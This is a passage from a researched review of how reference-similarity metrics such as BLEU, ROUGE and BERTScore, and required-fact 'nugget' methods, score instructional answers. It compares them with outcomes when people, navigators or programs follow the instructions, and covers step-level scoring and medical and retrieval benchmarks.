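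More importantly, the users chose the answer they preferred, and correctness can affect that choice only if they can recognize it. In the apartment example, a seller who has never heard of the 30-day wait won't notice that it is missing, and may well choose the faulty procedure because it is shorter and clearer. If that procedure also resembles the reference more closely overall, BLEU will score it higher too, matching the seller's preference for the faulty answer.

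Preferences are still some evidence of correctness, since users reject answers with mistakes they can see. Preferences are least informative for unfamiliar tasks, where people most need instructions.

### BLEU as a training reward

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU for training. A model writes eight answers to a prompt, and each answer gets a BLEU score against a reference. The training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely. They used 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, on which the model's first attempts had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives average scores on four tests of general instruction-following, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

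| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Rewards from a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Rewards from BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |

BLEU came close to the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama, though plain imitation did best there. Random rewards helped little or did harm, so the gains from BLEU were not just a side effect of extra training. BLEU was up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model.

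Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of cases, and the second did so in 52.5%. Those figures include ties, so the second rater preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The results support only rough equality between the models, especially since the raters agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.34 where both had a clear preference).

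A metric can be useful in training even if it is unreliable on any one answer. Training with BLEU compares tens of thousands of answers, each with other answers to the same prompt, so BLEU's rankings only have to be right more often than they are wrong.

The BLEU-trained model's factual claims were also more accurate than those of the other trained models on two of three sets of questions, and about as accurate as the reward-trained model's on the third. Chang and colleagues note that this test checks the claims within an answer, which may not together answer the question. For example, a bread recipe could get a perfect score even if it left out the baking time.

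## Do the scores predict whether instructions work when followed?

The most direct test of an instructional answer is *execution*, in which a person, robot or program follows the text and researchers observe the outcome. Researchers can see whether a missing step matters, and they can give full credit to a method that works even if it differs from the reference.

Executing instructions tests correctness and actionability together, so a failure doesn't show which one was lacking. If a cook burns the glazed nuts, the recipe may have given the wrong time, or it may have given no time and the cook guessed. But execution can expose vagueness that raters miss, because people often notice that a step is unclear only when they try to do it.

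### People following routes

For *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) had 37 people follow written directions through simulated buildings made from panoramic photographs. Short directions might be "Exit the bedroom, turn right, then enter the bathroom". Each person saw the text and the view from the starting point, then looked around and moved until they thought they had arrived. Three people tried each set of directions, for 11,886 attempts in total.

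The instructions came from new human writers, from two neural networks called Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, and from Crafty, a program that fills in templates. The researchers also damaged the human instructions in three ways. The table covers the 340 routes on which they tested every source.

| Instructions | Average words | Reached the goal | Followers' rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 54.1 | 75.1% | 4.25 |
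| Human, with phrases dropped, repeated or reordered | 52.0 | 62.6% | 3.85 |
| Human, with directions changed | 54.8 | 58.9% | 3.67 |
| Human, with objects and places swapped | 55.1 | 51.3% | 3.33 |
| EnvDrop | 22.3 | 47.7% | 3.83 |
| Crafty | 71.2 | 43.6% | 3.48 |
| Speaker-Follower | 24.7 | 42.3% | 3.64 |

Swapping objects and places lowered success the most, by 24 percentage points. Yet swapping the two rooms in the example route would still give a ROUGE-1 of 1.000 against the original.

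The followers' own ratings were also an imperfect guide to whether the instructions worked. They rated EnvDrop's instructions above the human-written ones with changed directions, although fewer people reached the goal with EnvDrop's. The rating question was whether the text contained mistakes, and a short, vague text can have few obvious mistakes and still leave people lost. These raters had at least tried the route, unlike the raters in the studies of human judgement described earlier.

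Zhao and colleagues then compared each text with three reference instructions for the same route. The next table shows 90% confidence intervals for Kendall's tau between each metric and the success rate. The nine systems are the seven sources above plus the two neural networks' instructions for 783 routes in other buildings. SPICE, a metric from image captioning, compares the objects, attributes and relations in two texts.

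| Metric | Single instructions, all sources | Single instructions, neural networks only | Nine systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.04 to 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| ROUGE | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.39 |
| SPICE | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.61 |
| BERTScore | 0.07 to 0.12 | 0.19 to 0.24 | −0.22 to 0.39 |

BLEU and ROUGE were useless for judging single instructions. BERTScore did better on instructions written by the neural networks, but its tau of about 0.2 means it ordered only around 60% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. A group of three software navigators that attempted the routes reached a tau of 0.21 to 0.27 on the same instructions. The researchers also trained a model to compare an instruction directly with the route, without a reference text, and it did about as well.

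At the system level, every metric's interval for correlation with success rate includes zero, so nine systems were too few to show a clear relationship. SPICE did correlate clearly with a stricter measure that gives less credit for success by a roundabout path, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.78. ROUGE's interval for that measure was −0.33 to 0.00. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend SPICE for comparing systems, but not for judging single instructions.

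Style may explain part of ROUGE's failure at the system level. The neural networks were trained on the same collection that supplied the references, while the new human writers used more than twice as many words, so a metric could score the networks higher for writing in the collection's style. But style cannot be the whole explanation, because ROUGE did no better on single instructions when the comparison included only the two networks.

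### Software following current models' instructions

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 report both similarity scores and the results of following model-written instructions, and the followers are usually software. The 2021 study with human followers appears to have no recent equivalent. Similarity scores are still the usual way to evaluate written route directions, according to *NavComposer* (2025), which proposes other measures.

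Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VTInstructor*, provide the best recent evidence, and it is more favourable to the metrics. Twelve general-purpose models wrote routes through simulated buildings after seeing a few examples in the references' style. A software navigator called CorrectNav then followed the routes, and an attempt succeeded if it ended within three metres of the goal. Five of the twelve show the pattern:

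| Model that wrote the route | ROUGE-L | SPICE | Navigator reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.387 | 0.180 | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.392 | 0.167 | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.348 | 0.144 | 35.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.348 | 0.122 | 29.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.337 | 0.119 | 21.7% |

The twelve models form 66 pairs. SPICE ranked 59 of those pairs in the same order as the navigator's success rate, while ROUGE-L matched that order for 54 and BLEU-4 for only 42. Guessing would match 33 on average. ROUGE-L can therefore help identify which model writes more usable routes, at least when the models differ widely and have all been exposed to the same style of instructions.

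The result may not extend to human followers. If CorrectNav was trained on instructions like the references, as such navigators usually are, unfamiliar wording could make it fail even when the directions are right. Instructions that resemble the references would then work better because their wording is familiar, which matters much less to people. The comparison is also between whole models, so it does not conflict with the near-zero correlations for single instructions in the 2021 study.

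Yang and colleagues also trained their own model, partly with rewards from BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and the captioning metric CIDEr. The navigator reached the goal 63.3% of the time with the model's route instructions, compared with 61.6% with human-written ones. The researchers report no navigation result from before the reward stage, so this doesn't prove that rewarding similarity made the instructions usable. The model had probably already gained most of its ability by imitating human instructions from the same collections. A version trained by imitation alone, without the paper's other additions, already had a ROUGE-L of 0.485, against 0.511 for the final model.

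*Goal-oriented Navigation Instruction Generation with Tour Video Priors* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also combines ROUGE-L and SPICE with a test in which a software navigator follows the instructions. It adds multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can distinguish a correct route from one with a wrong direction or a missing section.

Website guides are closer to everyday how-to advice. In *MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a software agent carries out tasks on working copies of websites, such as finding a shop's best-selling product, and writes a one-sentence instruction for a person at each step. The researchers score these guides against reference guides by averaging two BLEU and two ROUGE scores. Guides from a small Qwen model they had trained averaged 0.369 on tasks the model completed and 0.256 on tasks it failed.

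When different models are compared, the one with the higher ROUGE-L can complete fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 27.6% of the tasks with a ROUGE-L of 0.206, while the trained Qwen model completed 13.2% with a ROUGE-L of 0.280. The Qwen model had learned from reference guides for other tasks, so it could match their style without being as competent as Claude. Gan and colleagues therefore give a guide no credit in their main score unless the agent completed the task.

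Even so, success in *MAG* means that the agent's own clicks worked, not that anyone followed its guide. Only the references were checked for usefulness. One of the researchers read 50 of them and judged that 41 would let a first-time user finish the task. Most of the other nine lacked a step, often the last one, such as pressing "Post" or "Submit".

### Language models following instructions

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) used a language model to follow the instructions. For each of 24 tasks, such as turning "cat" into "cats", they showed a model five examples and asked it to write the instruction behind them. They then scored each instruction in two ways. The first was its highest BERTScore against up to ten correct human-written instructions. The second was *execution accuracy*, which measures how well InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow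 instructions, performed the task on 100 new inputs given only that instruction.

| Writer of the instructions | BERTScore | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| InstructGPT DaVinci (largest) | 44.4 | 43.6 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci (largest) | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| InstructGPT Curie | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| InstructGPT Ada | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 4.1 | 3.2 |
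| InstructGPT Babbage | −0.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3 Ada | −7.7 | 4.0 |

In both columns, people come first and the largest InstructGPT second, far ahead of the rest. Among the other seven models, BERTScore and execution rank 15 of the 21 pairs in the same order. BERTScore also exaggerates the differences between these models. The largest and smallest GPT-3 models are 22 points apart on BERTScore but only 2.5 apart on execution.

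Some of the weak models' BERTScores came from empty instructions. GPT-3 often wrote "Write an output for every input", which sounds like an instruction and resembles the references a little, but isn't actionable because it doesn't tell the follower what to do. Such instructions usually had very low execution accuracy.

Testing instructions by executing them also produces errors, because the result depends on the model that follows them. One common instruction for making plurals was to add an "s" to each word. InstructGPT often produced the right plural anyway, in one case turning "life" into "lives", so a wrong instruction got credit. In another task, the goal was to rewrite sentences in the passive voice. GPT-3's irrelevant text "The friend wrote the following output:" had a higher execution accuracy than InstructGPT's attempt, because the model following it often happened to rephrase the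 sentence in the passive. When the instruction for finding a word's opposite was "Reverse the input", InstructGPT spelled the word backwards.

### Computers running code

Code is the strictest test of whether similarity predicts success, because a computer runs a program exactly as written. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, and tested it on 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program passed if it gave the right output on every test.

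The researchers also computed the BLEU score of each program against a reference solution. For a given problem, the scores overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than working ones. In one problem, for example, the task is to add 1 to every number in a list, and the solution is "return [i + 1 for i in l]". Changing the plus to a minus keeps nine of the ten words and symbols but makes every answer wrong, while a correct program with an ordinary loop would look quite different. Chen and colleagues conclude that a better BLEU score may not mean more programs work. They show the overlap in charts for four problems and give no correlation, so the size of the effect is unclear.

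Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, asked developers to grade code from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). The developers read the code, so this is a study of expert ratings, but what they were judging was whether it would do the job. On short Python answers, no metric matched their ranking of models with 95% reliability when the scores differed by less than five points out of 100. Where ROUGE-L showed a statistically significant gap of two to five points, it disagreed with the developers about 12% of the time. For gaps above ten points, it never did. (Most of the "models" were mixtures that the researchers made by replacing some of a real model's answers with better or worse ones.)

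Evtikhiev and colleagues also explain why an average score doesn't show how many answers work. One task was to join the strings "a", "b" and "c". A useless answer that didn't join anything, and even got the list wrong, had a BLEU of 48. Suppose one model's answers are all like this and score 50, while half of another model's answers work and score 100, and the rest score 0. Both models average 50, but only the second solves any problems. The same could happen with recipes, since a model that always gets most of the steps right may never produce an edible dish.

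They do defend similarity scores for code that fails its tests. For example, one attempt to remove empty values from a dictionary (a table of names and values) won't run because of an extra bracket, which a programmer could fix in seconds. Another only lists the dictionary's values. Both fail, but the first is much more useful, and a similarity score might reflect that difference when a pass-or-fail test can't.

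### What carries over to everyday instructions

Alternative solutions and small changes with large effects cause the same problems when scoring prose as when scoring code. But a person, unlike a computer, can repair an instruction while following it. Nearly 59% of people reached the goal with directions that the researchers had deliberately changed. They took 61 seconds on average, against 54 with the intact text, and looked around more at the start. Their success therefore makes the directions look more correct than they were. Similarly, a mechanic told to "tighten the bolt to the correct torque" can look up the number, so a successful repair would reveal little about whether a beginner could have managed it.

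Researchers who test instructions by having people follow them need participants who resemble the intended readers. They also need to record the effort people put in, such as time, mistakes and facts looked up elsewhere. A language model is a doubtful substitute for a beginner because it may already know how to do the task.

Testing by execution is also only as reliable as the check on the outcome. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to the 164 Codex problems, and almost every model's pass rate fell because some programs that had passed were wrong. Tests of everyday tasks have the same weakness. Someone who follows the apartment instructions without the 30-day wait might complete the sale, and a test that ended with the signed transfer would count that as a success, even though a co-owner could still challenge the sale months later.

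Some instructions are too slow, costly or dangerous to test by having people follow them. For example, researchers should not ask a volunteer to follow an instruction to turn the power on before removing a switch.

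## What changes when the same metric is applied to parts of the reference?

When it isn't practical to have someone follow the instructions, evaluators can still learn more from a similarity metric by splitting the reference into sentences or steps and scoring each one. A low score then points to a particular step. But the evaluator has to combine the scores, and some ways of doing that completely hide a missing step.

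### Alternatives and parts

A metric may compare a candidate with several alternative references or with several parts of one reference, and the scores should be combined differently in each case. If three recipes for glazed nuts are all good, a candidate only has to resemble one of them, so evaluators usually keep the highest score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests language models on peer review, does this with BERTScore. But if the three texts are the beginning, middle and end of one recipe, a candidate needs to cover all of them. If evaluators kept only the highest score, a candidate could score well by covering just one.

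This mistake is easy to make with the BERTScore software, which treats a list of references as alternatives. If an evaluator enters the steps of one recipe as a list, the software returns the score for the best-matched step.

### Ways to combine the scores

Suppose the reference has n steps, and s(i, j) is the similarity between reference step i and candidate step j, from 0 to 1. Let b(i) be the highest similarity between reference step i and any candidate step. Four common rules are:

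best match = max over i of b(i)

mean = (1/n) × sum over i of b(i)

lowest part = min over i of b(i)

one-to-one assignment = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of s(i, j) over pairs of steps, with each step in at most one pair

If a candidate copies three of five steps exactly and omits the other two, and each omitted step scores 0, the rules give very different results:

| Rule | Score | What it rewards |
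|---|---|---|
| Best match | 1.0 | One well-matched step |
| Mean | 0.6 | Many well-matched steps |
| Lowest part | 0 | Having no poorly matched step |
| One-to-one assignment | 0.6 | A separate match for each step |

None of these rules accounts for how important each step is. The mean is 0.6 whether the two omitted steps include "turn off the power" or "lay out the tools", and the lowest part score is 0 even if both omitted steps were optional.

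### The switch instructions, sentence by sentence

Summary-level ROUGE-L, described earlier, already works by sentence. For the power-switch example, it matches these numbers of reference words:

| Reference sentence | A (correct paraphrase) | B ("on" for "off") | C (steps reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the power at the breaker (7 words) | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Then remove the old switch (5 words) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
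| Total, out of 12 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| F1 | 0.348 | 0.917 | 1.000 |

As before, C loses no points for its reversed steps. B still scores 0.917, but the split shows that the fault is in its first sentence, which matches only six of seven words. Its second sentence matches completely.

The split does not show that the fault is serious. "Switch off the power at the breaker" also matches six of the seven words, and it is a good instruction. A, the only safe candidate, still has the lowest score, and its two low-scoring sentences contain no errors.

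### What an average hides

Averaging the scores of the parts can undo the benefit of splitting the reference. Suppose a 300-word reference has 30 steps of ten words, and a candidate copies it but changes "off" to "on" in one step. That step's ROUGE-1 is 0.9 and the others score 1, so the mean is (29 + 0.9) / 30, or 0.997, the same as the score for the whole text. To benefit from the split, an evaluator has to look at the individual scores or at the lowest one. Even then, a step with two harmless synonyms would score 0.8, lower than the step with the dangerous change.

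Splitting the reference into steps helps more with omissions. Deleting a ten-word step lowers the whole text's ROUGE-1 only to 0.983, but the deleted step's own score falls to its overlap with the most similar remaining step, which may share only words like "the" and "and". The step's BERTScore drops less because even unrelated sentences get high raw scores. The evaluator therefore needs a floor for single steps, which may differ from the floor for whole answers.

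### Text beyond the encoder's limit

Splitting also lets an encoder process text that it would otherwise cut off. In an extreme case from *ItColBERT* (2026), which introduces a search model for Italian, every document in one collection exceeded the model's 512-token limit, so the model processed only about 20% of the text. The researchers split the documents into overlapping chunks of 2,000 characters and ranked each document by its highest-scoring chunk. The search score rose from 0.401 to 0.461 with no further training.

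Keeping only the best chunk's score makes sense for search, where one relevant passage may be all the user needs. It would be a bad rule for a repair guide, because a dangerous step in one chunk would not affect the score if another chunk matched well.

An evaluator can also encode a text in pieces without scoring each piece separately. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, feeds long texts to the encoder in overlapping windows of up to 8,192 tokens, then pools the token vectors and applies BERTScore's matching to the full texts. A sentence in the second window of one text can therefore be matched with a sentence in the third window of the other. This method still produces a single score, which does not show where the errors are.

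### Matching sentences instead of words

Amplayo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SMART*, proposed a metric that uses whole sentences where BERTScore uses tokens. For a candidate with m sentences and a reference with n, the simplest version, SMART-1, is:

precision = (1/m) × sum over candidate sentences c of [max over reference sentences r of match(c, r)]

recall = (1/n) × sum over reference sentences r of [max over candidate sentences c of match(r, c)]

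F1 combines precision and recall as usual. The match function can be any metric that scores the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 1, including ROUGE and BERTScore. SMART-1 ignores sentence order, but SMART-L accounts for it by adapting the longest common subsequence. It finds the matches with the highest total similarity that never go back to an earlier sentence. Several sentences in one text may match the same sentence in the other, which helps when one writer uses two sentences for what another puts in one.

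If match is 1 for sentences that give the same instruction and 0 otherwise, candidate C scores 1 on SMART-1 but 0.5 on SMART-L. Under SMART-L, matching C's first sentence to the reference's second rules out matching C's second to the reference's first, so only one of the two sentences counts.

Amplayo and colleagues tested SMART on the 16 summarization systems in SummEval. The table gives system-level Kendall's tau, averaged over human ratings of coherence, factuality, fluency and informativeness. ChrF counts shared sequences of characters, and BLEURT is an encoder trained to predict human ratings.

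| Metric | Whole text | As SMART-1's match function |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.503 | 0.490 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.211 | 0.498 |
| BLEU | 0.244 | 0.507 |
| chrF | 0.519 | 0.507 |
| BERTScore | 0.161 | 0.519 |
| BLEURT | 0.403 | 0.603 |

Some of these gains are large, but splitting may not be the cause. SMART also compares each summary with the original news article and keeps whichever score is higher, while the whole-text metrics in the table use only the reference summaries. When the researchers removed the article, the average tau for SMART with BLEURT fell to −0.131, below the 0.403 for BLEURT on whole texts. They suspected that poor reference summaries caused the drop, because people in an earlier study had rated them below the systems' summaries. When they used the best system's summary as the reference instead, tau rose to 0.344.

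Instructional answers seldom come with a source article, so the results without one are more relevant. These results do not support the idea that splitting alone brings a metric closer to human ratings. However, the test covered only short news summaries, and SMART's advantage over ROUGE generally grew as the summaries got longer.

### One step or two?

The steps in two sets of instructions rarely correspond one to one. Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *TaskLAMA*, where they compared steps from PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, with reference steps written by people. The reference set had 12,118 steps for 1,612 everyday tasks, such as installing a light switch.

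Earlier researchers calculated precision by finding each generated step's similarity to its best match in the reference, then averaging these similarities. Yuan and colleagues show that a model can raise this score by repeating itself. Suppose a generated answer has two steps, one with a similarity of 0.6 to a reference step and one that matches nothing. Its precision is (0.6 + 0) / 2, or 0.3. If the answer repeats the first step, precision rises to (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 3, or 0.4, and recall does not change.

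One-to-one assignment removes this incentive. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The repeated step goes unmatched, so precision falls to 0.6 / 3, or 0.2.

But strict pairing also penalizes harmless differences in how people divide a task into steps. If the reference has "add salt" and "add pepper" as separate steps, a candidate with "add salt and pepper" can match only one of them. Candidate A in the switch example has the same problem, because its single sentence covers both reference sentences. It contains 2/7 of the words in the first and 2/5 of those in the second, for a mean of 0.34. With one-to-one pairing, only the second match counts, and the score drops to 0.20.

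Yuan and colleagues therefore added a relaxed version in which one step can match two. The table shows F1, multiplied by 100, for three sets of steps. For the two assignment scores, the similarity of two steps is the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors.

| Candidate steps | ROUGE-1, whole text | One-to-one | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's title, repeated | 12.2 | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| One list from PaLM | 33.1 | 40.1 | 48.1 |
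| Several lists from PaLM, merged | 32.5 | 35.3 | 47.5 |

Repeating the title gives the reader no instructions, yet it gets 86% of the one-to-one score of PaLM's list, compared with only 37% of the list's whole-text ROUGE-1 score. The step-level score is more detailed, but it has a higher floor because a title such as "install a light switch" is somewhat similar to every step of the task.

Merging several lists raised one-to-one recall from 40.9 to 51.0, because the lists sometimes had complementary steps, but lowered precision from 41.9 to 28.0. Whether merging looks harmful depends mostly on the pairing rule, since it lowers F1 by 4.8 points under strict pairing and by 0.6 under the relaxed rule. The paper compares the scores only with one another, not with human ratings, so it doesn't show which rule is better.

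### Scoring the order separately

Once an evaluator has matched the steps, it can score their order separately. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with instructions for biology experiments. Each step has an action, the objects it applies to, and parameters such as temperature. The researchers trained one version of their model with rewards from BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and another with rewards from a step-by-step comparison.

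| Measure | Whole-text rewards | Step-by-step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 45.52 | 43.62 |
| ROUGE-L | 50.12 | 50.02 |
| Agreement of step content | 38.74 | 46.60 |
| Agreement of action order (LCS) | 63.41 | 75.34 |

ROUGE-L does not distinguish the two versions, although their agreement with the reference's order differs by 12 points. The second version had an advantage on the last two measures because its training rewarded similar measures. Sun and colleagues describe the last two as measures of executability, but they compare answers with a reference and do not involve doing the experiment.

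Whole-text scores agree better with the step scores when the models have not been trained on either. For the nine models that Sun and colleagues group as closed-source, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, ROUGE-L puts 26 of the 36 model pairs in the same order as the step-content score. So an evaluator who only wants a rough ranking of models may gain little from splitting the reference.

The step-by-step reward is also strict about matters of style. It multiplies the score by a factor based on the number of steps:

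factor = cos(πd / 2M)

Here d is the difference in the number of steps, and M is 60% of the number of steps in the reference, rounded down (minimum 1). The factor is 0 if d is M or more. If the reference has five steps and the candidate harmlessly splits one into two, d is 1 and M is 3, so the candidate loses 13% of its score. Each later step then loses about another 9% of its content score for being one place too late. A candidate can lose all its credit for order by swapping two steps that could go in either order.

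*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how strict an exact-order test is. Rahmani and colleagues shuffled the steps of wikiHow procedures and asked models to put them back in order, though they note that some actions can be swapped without harm. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered the exact order 63% of the time, and only 33% for procedures with nine or more steps. When the same model wrote whole procedures, a language model acting as judge found no critical failure in 92% of them. Because the two tasks differ, the gap between these scores does not measure how many of the "wrong" orders would work.

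A fairer score needs to account for which steps depend on which. Yuan and colleagues had people record these dependencies for every task, 11,105 in all. In their recipe for mayonnaise, for example, four of the nine steps can go in any order. They pair the candidate's steps with the reference's, then compare what has to come immediately before and after each one. This approach can penalize removing the switch before turning off the power without penalizing harmless swaps, but someone has to write down the dependencies first.

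*ProtoAct* (2026) converts laboratory instructions into actions for a robot and scores the actions, parameter values and order separately. This distinguishes a wrong temperature from steps in the wrong order. A language model then checks for risks that these scores may miss.

### Steps that depend on their context

A step can lose its meaning when it is separated from the steps around it. In "Put it on the grill", "it" could be a lobster tail or the plastic tray the tail came on, and the step would get the same score either way. BERTScore's contextual vectors normally reduce this problem somewhat, but not if the encoder processes each step separately. Yuan and colleagues told their writers to avoid such wording, which is very common in recipes from the web.

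When Rahmani and colleagues evaluated a single step written by a model, they inserted it at its position in the full reference procedure and had the judge read all of it. The judge could then see whether the step repeated an earlier one or conflicted with a later one, which a comparison of two isolated steps could not have shown.

Splitting the text into smaller pieces makes the loss of context worse. In *Computational Analysis of Semantic Connections Between Herman Melville's Reading and Writing*, Habib, Barney Smith and Olsen-Smith (2026) used BERTScore to look in Melville's work for traces of books he had read. They split the texts both into sentences and into consecutive five-word pieces. One of those pieces is "appear to be under more", which means little on its own. The boundaries also depend on where the counting starts, so one extra word at the beginning changes every later piece.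 In a repair guide, such a split could put "do not" at the end of one piece and "touch the wires" at the start of the next.

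## What changes when the parts become required facts or steps?

ROUGE and BERTScore measure similarity even when an evaluator applies them to one step at a time. An evaluator can instead check whether the candidate answer states the step, in any words. The unit of scoring is then a *required point*, one fact or step that an acceptable answer must contain. Researchers also call these points nuggets, content units or must-have statements.

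Evaluators extract the points from one or more trusted texts and decide which are essential. A person or a language model then checks whether the candidate includes each one, and the evaluators combine the results into a score. For the power-switch instructions, a minimal list is "turn off the power" and "remove the old switch". In a stricter list, the first point is "turn off the power before touching the switch".

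| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | Minimal list | Stricter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 0.348 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| B ("on" for "off") | 0.917 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| C (steps reversed) | 1.000 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

A, the only safe candidate, now gets full marks, because anyone who understands "cut electricity" will accept it as turning off the power. C loses a point only on the stricter list, since the minimal list doesn't require the steps to be in order. Both dangerous candidates still get at least half marks.

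### The Pyramid method

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published the Pyramid method in 2004 to evaluate summaries. Several people summarize the same material, and annotators then identify the separate facts in those summaries, however each writer worded them. The weight of a fact is the number of summaries that contain it. (The expert annotations that Deutsch and Roth used to take ROUGE and BERTScore apart were of this kind.) A candidate's score compares the facts it chose with the best choice it could have made:

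pyramid score = total weight of the candidate's facts / highest total weight possible with the same number of facts

Suppose four people write instructions for replacing a switch. All four include "turn off the power" and "remove the old switch", three include "check that the wires are dead", and one includes "photograph the wiring". A candidate with the power, removal and photograph steps has a weight of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The best three steps have a weight of 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so the candidate scores 9/11, or 0.82. A step that none of the writers mentioned would add no weight but would raise the number of steps, so padding lowers the score.

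A candidate that contained only "turn off the power" would score 4/4, or 1. A later version of the method prevents this by using the average number of facts in the references, which is three here. The same candidate would then score 4/11, or 0.36.

The weights measure how many writers mentioned a fact or step, not how much it matters. Experienced electricians might all leave out the check for live wires because they do it without thinking, and its weight would then be zero. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a later variant in which several assessors rate each fact's importance directly and the evaluator combines their ratings.

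### Must-have statements in medical answers

For *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), six doctors answered 201 medical questions that patients had asked on an online health service. Six other doctors divided the answers into 1,589 statements, starting from drafts by GPT-4. Through discussion, they agreed that 892 statements were crucial to tell the patient ("must have") and marked the other 697 as "nice to have". The work cost about $29,500, or $147 per answer, whereas the web procedures in *How2Everything* cost under two cents each.

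Two scores follow from the list:

comprehensiveness = must-have statements that the candidate implies / all must-have statements

hallucination rate = number of statements of either kind that the candidate contradicts

In one example, a doctor warns that combining Buspar, an anxiety drug, with Zoloft, an antidepressant, may increase the risk of a dangerous reaction called serotonin syndrome. The model's answer contains the claim that the two drugs have no known major interactions. It scores 0 for comprehensiveness and has one contradiction. An answer that left out the warning would also lose credit for it but would have no contradiction, so the two scores together distinguish leaving out a warning from contradicting it.

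A statement can also allow for alternatives. For high blood pressure in diabetic patients, doctors may recommend either of two types of drug, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, but not both together. *K-QA* includes both the choice and the restriction in a single must-have statement. Evaluators could similarly write "clear the blockage with a plunger or by cleaning the trap", as long as they think of both methods.

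To test the automatic scoring, three physicians compared 50 model answers with 402 statements, judging whether the answers implied each statement, contradicted it or did neither. Any two physicians agreed 83.2% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 83.0% of the time. GPT-4 was probably somewhat less reliable than the physicians, though Manes and colleagues conclude that it performs at a comparable level. A majority verdict is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. If every disagreement was two against one, the average physician agreed with the majority about 92% of the time, although that figure is inflated because each physician's own vote helps make up the majority.

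The models in *K-QA* date from 2023, so their results are mainly useful for showing that coverage and contradiction scores can rank models differently. GPT-4 with three example answers in its prompt covered the most must-have statements, 67.7%, and contradicted 25.4 statements per 100 questions. GPT-3.5 with the same examples and retrieved medical pages covered 62.9% but contradicted 15.4 per 100. An evaluator who looked only at coverage would have picked GPT-4, which contradicted the doctors more often.

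### Vital nuggets in search-based answers

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, began using a similar method in 2003. Its assessors list "nuggets", facts that they can judge present or absent in an answer, and label each one "vital" if a good answer must include it or "okay" if it is worth including but not required. In 2024 TREC revived the method for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and then writes an answer from what it finds.

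Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, tested whether GPT-4o could take over the assessors' work. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully states:

strict vital score = vital nuggets fully stated / all vital nuggets

One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Four of the vital nuggets were that they captured and sold slaves to Europeans, waged wars to capture more, exchanged slaves for firearms, and were crucial to the scale of the trade. GPT-4o judged that one system's answer fully stated the first and last of these, partly stated the exchange for firearms, and omitted the wars. Partial statements get no credit, so the answer scores 2/4, or 0.5, on these four nuggets.

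An assessor took about two and a half hours per question to write a list by hand, and about one hour to edit a draft written by GPT-4o. The researchers compared scores for 45 sets of answers, each from one system.

When GPT-4o both made the lists and checked the answers, its ranking of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with the ranking from human-edited lists and human checking, so about 94% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. With lists that people had written from scratch, tau was lower, at 0.727, partly because there were only 20 questions. For the answers to a single question, the average tau with the human-edited lists was 0.490, or about 75% of pairs in the same order. It rose to 0.662 when people edited the list and GPT-4o only checked the answers. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic version is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers, which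 someone looking for a bad recipe would need to do.

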